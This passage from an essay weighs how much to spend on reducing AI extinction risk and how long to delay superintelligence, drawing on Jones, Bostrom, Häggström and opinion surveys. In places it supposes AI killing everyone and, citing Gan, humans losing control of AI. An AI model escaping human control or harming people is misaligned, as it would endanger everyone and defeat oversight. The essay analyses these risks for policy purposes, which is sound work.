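Charles Jones's earlier paper asked how much risk to accept in return for economic growth. His *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of roughly 0.3 per cent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should pay up to $100,000, more than a year's GDP per head, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death.

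In his model, a person with income *y* spends *x* on safety and consumes the rest. At the end of a period, everyone either dies or goes on to enjoy a future worth *V*. She chooses *x* to maximise:

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Here *u* is the well-being she gets from consumption, β discounts the future, and δ(*x*) is the chance of extinction. She should keep spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much to her as the safety it would buy.

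Jones assumes that the period lasts ten years, that the risk is 1 per cent without any spending, and that no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of the possible reduction, lowering the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent. If future generations count for nothing, he finds that society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent.

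The recommended share falls to 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is half as large and rises to 23.2 per cent if it is twice as large. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, the share is 7.2 per cent. If it would remove four-fifths, the share also falls, to 12.5 per cent, because society then needs to spend less to remove most of that risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The average share was 8.1 per cent, but in a third of the runs it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it.

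However, the March 2025 version of the paper appears to contain a mistake that makes these shares much too high. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60 per cent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years adds up to 158 per cent of a year's GDP, more than twice that value, and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The model seems to compare the benefit, measured in years of consumption, with the cost of one year of spending instead of ten.

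We can correct this by counting the cost in all ten years. The table keeps Jones's other assumptions. Its last column includes his case of modest concern for the future, in which one more generation of the same size as the present one counts, and each newborn's life is worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old.

| Extinction risk over ten years | Share of GDP to spend each year, living people only | With one future generation |
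| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Nothing | 4.9% |
| 2% | Nothing | 12.5% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 22% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 29.5% |

Jones's published answer for a 1 per cent risk is therefore the right answer for a 10 per cent risk. If we count only people alive today, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. The correction also makes the choice of moral view matter more. At a risk of 1 or 2 per cent, someone who counts only existing people would spend nothing, while someone who also counts one further generation would spend more than most countries do on defence.

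Growiec and Prettner reach a similarly large figure by a different method. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), they estimate how much consumption society would give up to be certain of avoiding disaster while still enjoying very fast growth. Even if the danger is as small as the AI researcher Yann LeCun believes, which they represent with probabilities of 1 per cent, they find it worth giving up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year for ever. But this figure is for removing the risk completely, which nobody can currently offer.

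### What people spend now

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers, lists about $550 million in AI safety grants for 2025 and projects about $1.8 billion for 2026. Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, with $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are guesses, and a few grants appear twice because some funders give to others on the list.

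These totals leave out government spending and the AI companies' own research. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. The companies say little about their budgets, but Anthropic has estimated how it divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's research and development compute in one week. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* gives a range of 6 to 12 per cent for safety monitoring, though EconoTimes applies the 12 per cent figure to research led by AI. Either figure is well below the third of research budgets that Yoshua Bengio and others called for in 2024.

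Suppose the leading companies together spent $100 billion a year on research and put 6 per cent of it into safety. That $6 billion plus the grants would come to nearly $8 billion, about 0.025 per cent of American GDP. In a January interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. He said he could not give the exact number, but it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

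Shulman and Thornley budgeted up to $1 billion a year for reducing AI risk and estimated actual spending at less than $100 million. Grantmakers alone now expect to spend more than $1 billion a year, so any case for spending even more has to rely on newer estimates of the danger or on work whose cost Shulman and Thornley did not estimate.

### The most worth paying for a tenth of a point

Suppose a government could pay to reduce the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, each American should be willing to pay up to $14,200 for that reduction. For 330 million people, the total is $4.7 trillion, which is about 15 per cent of one year's GDP, or 1.5 per cent a year if spread over a decade.

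People in poorer countries cannot pay as much. But if everyone values their life at the same multiple of income as Americans do, the world as a whole should also pay up to 15 per cent of a year's output. On the existing-people view, the limit would be higher if superintelligence is likely to give survivors much longer lives, since people alive today would then have more to lose.

We now add future lives, each with the same value as a present one. In the table, we assume 130 million births a year, except in the last row, where we use Bostrom's smaller estimate of how many biological humans the supercluster could hold.

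| Who counts | Lives at stake | Most worth paying, in years of world output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alive now | 8.2 billion | 0.15 |
| Everyone born later as well, discounted by 3% a year | 12.5 billion | 0.23 |
| Everyone born in the next 1,000 years as well, no discount | 138 billion | 2.5 |
| A settled supercluster | 10^23 | About 2 trillion |

At the discount rate that governments often use, counting all future generations raises the justified spending by only 50%. Without discounting, counting just the next thousand years of people on Earth would justify spending more than the world produces in two years. So someone who cares about future people can still recommend a budget close to the one justified by existing people alone, if she discounts future lives as economists discount money. Most longtermists refuse to do that because it makes a death in 2126 count for about a twentieth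 as much as a death today.

No one could follow the last row as a budget. In practice, someone with a cosmic-stakes view should want to keep spending until the next dollar would protect the future better if spent on something else. Taxes high enough to impoverish a country could bring down its government or start a war, so even on this view, spending should stop well short of total output.

### Nobody knows what a dollar buys

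All of these budgets depend on how much risk the money removes, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that their programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Imagining these worlds makes the claim clearer but gives no evidence for it. Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk is also a guess. On the figures above, Shulman and Thornley expect the first billion dollars to remove about twenty times as much risk as Jones does, which largely explains why their programme passes while his corrected model recommends no spending at a 1 per cent risk.

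We can instead ask how much the spending has to reduce the risk. At $14.2 million per life, and counting only living Americans, $1.8 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of extinction by one chance in 2.6 million. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, that is about a 26,000th of the risk. It is hard to believe that a year of competent work by thousands of researchers would do less. Spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years has to lower the risk by 0.066 percentage points, a fifteenth of a 1 per cent risk. That is possible, but I don't think anyone has good grounds to be confident that it would happen.

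So despite the objection, even someone who counts only people alive today has a case for spending several times as much as now, but they would need a high estimate of the risk to justify spending hundreds of billions a year. There may also be limits on how quickly funders can spend more money well. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, by the founders of a new funding platform, predicts that billions of dollars will arrive in the field and says there are too few grantmakers to judge where the money should go.

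A stronger version of the objection is that some safety spending could increase the danger. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that legitimate safety research can also make AI more capable. If a project adds more risk by hastening a dangerous system than it removes by making that system safer, placing a higher value on life makes the project look worse. This matters most on the cosmic-stakes view. With 10^23 lives at stake, almost any reduction in risk is worth its price and almost any increase is intolerable, so the case for a project depends almost entirely on whether it lowers or raises the risk.

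Gan also shows that it can matter where the computing power for safety comes from. In his model, a company can take it from its customers or from its work on new capabilities, and taking it from customers does not delay new capabilities. In one scenario, customers give up services equal to about two months of normal use during the dangerous period, which cuts the chance of losing control of AI from 25 to 14 per cent. Gan warns that such numbers follow from judgements about risk and are not estimates of it. But if the effect were even a tenth as large, existing people would get a safer launch without waiting longer for cures. The only objection from a cosmic-stakes view would then be that the company could have slowed down as well.

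## Whose interests and wishes count among the living

Most of the calculations so far average over everyone alive, which hides a disagreement within the existing-people view. A woman of 85 will probably be dead in ten years, while her great-grandson could wait 40 years and still expect to see superintelligence, so they have no reason to want the same launch date.

### Who gains from an early launch

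Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch than people who are secure and satisfied. He gives no separate dates for these groups, but we can calculate some from his timing model. For the table, we assume that the yearly chance of death is 5 per cent at age 80 and doubles with every eight years of age, which is roughly right for rich countries. We also assume that research cuts launch risk by 10 per cent a year, that survivors live another 1,400 years on average, and that each person cares only about the length of her own life.

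| Person | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% | Risk at launch in the 50% case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient with about two years to live | None | None | 50% |
| Aged 80 | None | 3 years | 37% |
| Aged 60 | 5 years | 10 years | 17% |
| Aged 40 | 15 years | 19 years | 7% |
| Aged 20 | 25 years | 29 years | 2% |

On the cosmic-stakes view, the best waits in these two cases were 29 and 38 years. The best wait for a selfish 20-year-old is therefore much closer to the cosmic-stakes answer than to the best wait for her grandfather. Her chance of dying in any given year stays below about one in a thousand until she is 35, so she can wait for researchers to make the launch safer at almost no risk to herself.

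Poverty affects how long someone should want to wait for the launch mainly by changing how much their life would improve afterwards. In Bostrom's model, two people might both have the average life expectancy, discount the future by 3 per cent a year and face a starting risk of 50 per cent. The best wait would be about 11 years for the one whose life would be no better after the launch, but only about four for the one whose life would be ten times as good.

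This assumes that he would share in the benefits. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, but leaves that question out of his paper. So the claim that the poor gain from an early launch depends partly on how generous rich countries and AI companies would be.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Simply adding up years of life already favours the old. Suppose the world contained only an 80-year-old man and a 20-year-old woman, with a starting risk of 50 per cent and the other assumptions as before.

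| Launch date | His expected remaining life | Her expected remaining life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In 3 years (best for him) | 750 years | 880 years |
| In 7 years (highest total) | 670 years | 1,060 years |
| In 29 years (best for her) | 12 years | 1,350 years |

The date with the highest total is much closer to his preferred date than to hers, because he loses nearly everything if they wait for her date, while she loses only about a third of her expected life if they launch on his.

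Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, moves the date further toward the one he prefers. If each year he gained counted three times as much as a year for her, the best wait would fall from about seven years to four. Bostrom expects this effect in the real world because badly off people have less to lose and more to gain from the gamble, and those who are old or ill cannot wait for better odds.

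Bostrom concludes that taking poverty into account doesn't reverse his result, even though populations in poor countries are younger and younger people can wait longer. People in poor countries still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. This gap is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which is more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries.

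The argument also depends on who counts as worse off. An 80-year-old has few years left, but he has already had more life than most people who have ever lived. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer weakens a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will each die at 30 unless given a drug that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim, and if anything the 20-year-old does, since he will die sooner.

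The example works because both would die at the same age. If a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old each had a year to live, and the drug would give either of them twenty more, most people would probably save the 20-year-old. That judgement fits another of Bostrom's measures, the total length of a person's life. He thinks that in wealthy countries this measure also favours an earlier launch, because continuing medical progress should give today's young people longer lives than most of their elders. He is less sure about poor countries, where many children die in infancy.

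But he measures how well off people would be if superintelligence never came. A prioritarian could reasonably measure how their lives actually turn out instead. If a launch in seven years killed everyone, the woman in the example would have lived for 27 years and the man for 87. She would be far worse off over her whole life, and giving extra weight to people who end up like her is a reason to wait until the launch is safer. Prioritarianism therefore shortens the timeline only if we identify the worst off before the launch. I don't see a strong reason to prefer that to identifying them afterwards, when some people have lost most of a normal life.

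Giving priority to the worse off can also weaken the earlier case for delaying superintelligence while medicine advances. Suppose doctors expected to halt ageing in thirty years without superintelligence. People who would live to see it could safely wait for the launch, but those who would die before then would be much worse off than everyone else. On Bostrom's account, a prioritarian should give their interests more weight, and these people would want the launch soon.

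### Is a life full at seventy?

Some people think that dying at 40 is a tragedy but that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from further years. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. If it is right, most of the 1,400 years in his model are worth almost nothing, and only the young have much left to lose.

On the death rates above, a 20-year-old can already expect to live about 47.6 of the 50 years before her seventieth birthday. A perfectly safe launch today would raise that to about 49.1. If years after 70 counted for nothing and life got no better, she should accept at most a 3 per cent risk of death from the launch. If every year counted equally, she should accept up to 96 per cent. An 80-year-old would have no years at stake if years after 70 didn't count, so he would have little ground for hurrying her.

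Better living conditions would still count, as Bostrom says. On the full-cup view, her limit would rise from 3 to about 52 per cent if life after the launch were twice as good. So the view makes people cautious only if they also doubt that superintelligence would greatly improve their remaining decades.

Bostrom thinks the idea rests on confusing age with what usually comes with it. Old people today often live with pain, several illnesses, loneliness and the deaths of their friends, so more years may understandably seem unattractive. But if a person were restored to youthful health, and her friends and family could also expect to keep living, it is hard to see why her next year should lose its value just because she was born seventy years ago.

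He also cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients over 80 how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who would make medical decisions for them underestimated this reluctance, and patients still alive a year later were willing to give up even less.

This is good evidence against the literal claim that life stops being worth much at 70. But the patients were deciding about a year they could easily imagine, and their answers don't show how anyone would value a three-hundredth year. Extra years could gradually lose value without becoming worthless at any particular age, as Bostrom assumes in some of his models.

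Another version appeals to fairness, and bioethicists call it "fair innings". Someone who holds it can grant that an 80-year-old values his next year as much as anyone, yet still think a child has a stronger claim to reach a normal age. In a footnote, Bostrom distinguishes it from the full-cup view and says that everyone's fair share would presumably rise if people normally lived to 500. His arguments about health and vigour show that old people have a lot to gain from superintelligence, but they don't refute fair innings, because they don't show that old people may risk children's lives to get it.

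### What living people want besides more years

People also want things that a count of healthy years doesn't measure. They want their children to flourish, and many want humanity to continue after they die. When Bostrom posted his paper on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one critic objected that the analysis left out these wishes and the wish to live in a world one can understand.

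Bostrom replied that he was not claiming the person-affecting view was correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He wanted to work out the implications of one part of a fuller ethics, since that part might later be represented in a moral parliament. He pointed out that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for parents favours hurrying. Most people already don't understand how most of the technology they use works, and he thought AI could help them understand the world by explaining it better or by improving their minds.

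In the paper, he expects the effects of concern for relatives to roughly cancel out. The two-person example suggests that they might not. If the 80-year-old and the 20-year-old were grandfather and granddaughter, and each cared as much about the other as about themselves, both would want the launch in about seven years. The grandfather's preferred date would move four years later and the granddaughter's 22 years earlier, because the date matters more to him. Real families may differ, particularly if people care more about their grandchildren than their grandchildren care about them.

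Bostrom has a harder time setting aside the wish that humanity should continue. He left it to the impersonal analysis that he has postponed, but a living woman's wish for the world to go on after she dies is a fact about an existing person. Someone who counts only existing people but thinks their wishes matter should include hers, even though unborn people have no claim of their own on this view.

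The next table estimates how much difference this would make. It again covers the whole population, with realistic death rates, a 50 per cent starting risk, 10 per cent safety progress and a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year. We also assume that the wish counts even if the person who has it dies before the launch.

| How much each living person values humanity's survival | Best wait |
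| --- | --- |
| Not at all | 15 years |
| A tenth as much as her own 1,400 years of life | 15.5 years |
| As much as her own 1,400 years | 20 years |
| Ten times as much | 30 years |
| So much that nothing else matters | 38 years |

A mild concern for posterity hardly changes the best date, but a very strong one brings it close to the date that is best on the cosmic-stakes view. This concern would matter more for people who see little value in living for centuries, because it would compete with a smaller personal gain.

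Another critic on the forum went further, arguing that caring about existing people is not the same as being indifferent to extinction so long as everyone alive dies content, because existing people are not indifferent to it. The critic compared the paper's assumption to asking what a sociopath should do, and expected that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to live happily. Governments also plan decades ahead for the climate and much longer for nuclear waste.

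Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on amenities for present citizens than on either of these, and often leave their successors with large debts. He thinks "benefit currently existing citizens" describes governments' behaviour less badly than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. He is probably right, but his critic had not claimed that people care equally about future generations, and people who spend most of their income on themselves can still be appalled at the thought that nobody will come after them.

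The critic also argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on remote chances of immortality. This is only partly right. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1 per cent chance of 1,400 years is a bad bet if failure means death, and no elixir ever came close to offering that. But if people in 1750 had owned a machine with a 10 per cent chance of granting such lives and a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, using it would have been the better choice under the simplest version of the model. The people now alive, whose interests are supposed to be decisive, would then probably never have existed.

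Barnett doubts that concern for the distant future is strong enough to matter much. He notes that birth rates are falling worldwide, that people discount the future heavily in their own finances, and that voters have put cheap fossil fuels ahead of the climate. He also cites the finding by Schubert and colleagues that most people, when asked plainly, do not regard extinction as uniquely bad. He thinks concern for the future would have to be very strong to outweigh a person's interest in escaping Alzheimer's disease or keeping her parents alive.

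His examples are weaker than they look. A couple may stop at one child because housing is expensive, and still care just as much whether humanity survives. A petrol car driver knows that giving up the car would make almost no difference to the climate, whereas preventing extinction would completely fulfil her wish for humanity to survive. Still, the table supports his main point. People's concern for humanity's survival would move the launch date by even five years only if they valued it as much as their own chance at 1,400 years of life, and nothing they do now shows that they do.

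Barnett's deeper complaint is that if 10^23 possible people count, the living count for almost nothing by comparison. Counting the wishes of the living avoids this problem, because future people then matter only as much as the living want them to. Believers in cosmic stakes will find this dependence unsatisfactory, because future people would lose their protection if the living stopped caring about them.

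Some wishes concern the technology itself. One reader of the paper pointed out that many people, religious or not, distrust the pursuit of immortality and might find a world remade by superintelligence almost as repellent as the end of humanity. Bostrom's model counts a successful launch as 1,400 good years, but for these people it could be a loss.

### Asking people first

Häggström thinks most people would be baffled if asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doesn't expect them to answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. Someone could reply that these people are confused about their own interests and would accept a large risk if they thought it through. Häggström calls that paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects a kind that seeks long lives for people at a 95 per cent risk of killing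 them all.

His alternative is informed consent, which he defended in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He admits that requiring everyone to agree, which would amount to a ban, may be too much. In his 2026 essay he complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which he takes as a sign of elitism.

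When a reader raised a similar worry about the surgery analogy, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone can still analyse the risks to help her choose. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, though it doesn't settle who the patient is when the operation is on everybody. Bostrom added that the real decision will probably not come from the most legitimate process.

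The obvious objection to Häggström is that delay is also imposed without consent. People would die while the world prepared a referendum, without being asked whether they wanted to wait. If superintelligence could have saved them, the majority arguably gambled with their lives too. Häggström could answer, like some of Barnett's readers, that failing to save people is not the same as killing them. That distinction helps explain why the launch needs special permission, but it is less convincing if the launch would probably succeed and a dying person is begging for it.

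A vote would also treat the oldest people badly. If every adult voted for the date best for her own lifespan, the deciding voter would be about 40 and, with a 50 per cent starting risk, would want to wait roughly 19 years, whereas a wait of about 15 years would give existing people the most years of life in total. People over 65 would be outvoted because they are only a tenth of the world's population, although many of them have the most at stake. A prioritarian should find this troubling, and might want a vote to set the highest acceptable risk but not the date.

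A majority vote would also not solve the problem of consent for everyone else. If 60 per cent of people agreed, the launch would still endanger 3.3 billion who had refused or been too young to vote. Under ordinary medical ethics, a ward full of patients cannot vote to operate on one who objects. Häggström's threshold is best understood as a minimum condition that stops a few executives from deciding alone, but cannot give each person the protection that consent gives a patient.

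Informing voters may be the hardest part, since experts' estimates of the risk range from almost zero to near certainty. Voters could still set a condition, for example that independent assessors put the risk below some level. But they would then rely on the assessors, and the level they chose would depend on how strongly they believed in cures that nobody has developed yet.

Someone with a cosmic-stakes view may welcome Häggström's demand because it would slow AI development, but she should not rely on it. If five billion people voted to accept a 20 per cent risk next year, the demand would be met. On her view, the launch could still be a terrible mistake, because nobody can ask the people who would never be born.

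### What people say when asked

Surveys suggest that a rapid launch currently lacks majority support, at least in the United States. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two policies. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Nine per cent wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer such rules. Gallup's question did not mention extinction or longer lives, and some respondents may have been thinking mainly about their personal data.

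In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. In the survey, 64 per cent said that it should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for restrictions, so its wording deserves some caution. The 64 per cent also includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe and people who would never accept it. These two groups disagree about whether to go ahead in exactly the cases where the existing-people view favours doing so.

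The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with a median of 34 per cent across the 25 countries it surveyed that year and only 16 per cent in South Korea. A worldwide vote might therefore be closer than American polls suggest, though being relaxed about AI in daily life is very different from accepting a risk of death.

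None of these surveys asked how large a chance of extinction people would accept, or what they would want in return. The thresholds that Coleman and colleagues reported are about people's priorities, not the risk they would accept. A person can refuse to run a 5 per cent risk of extinction without thinking it more urgent than health care or poverty.

Some older evidence about the benefit side comes from a 2013 Pew survey, which asked about 2,000 American adults whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Fifty-six per cent said they would not, although about two-thirds thought most other people would. Bostrom could say that many of them were picturing forty extra years of frailty, and he may be right. A fairer question would specify youthful health, include the respondent's family and friends, and state the chance that everyone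 dies.
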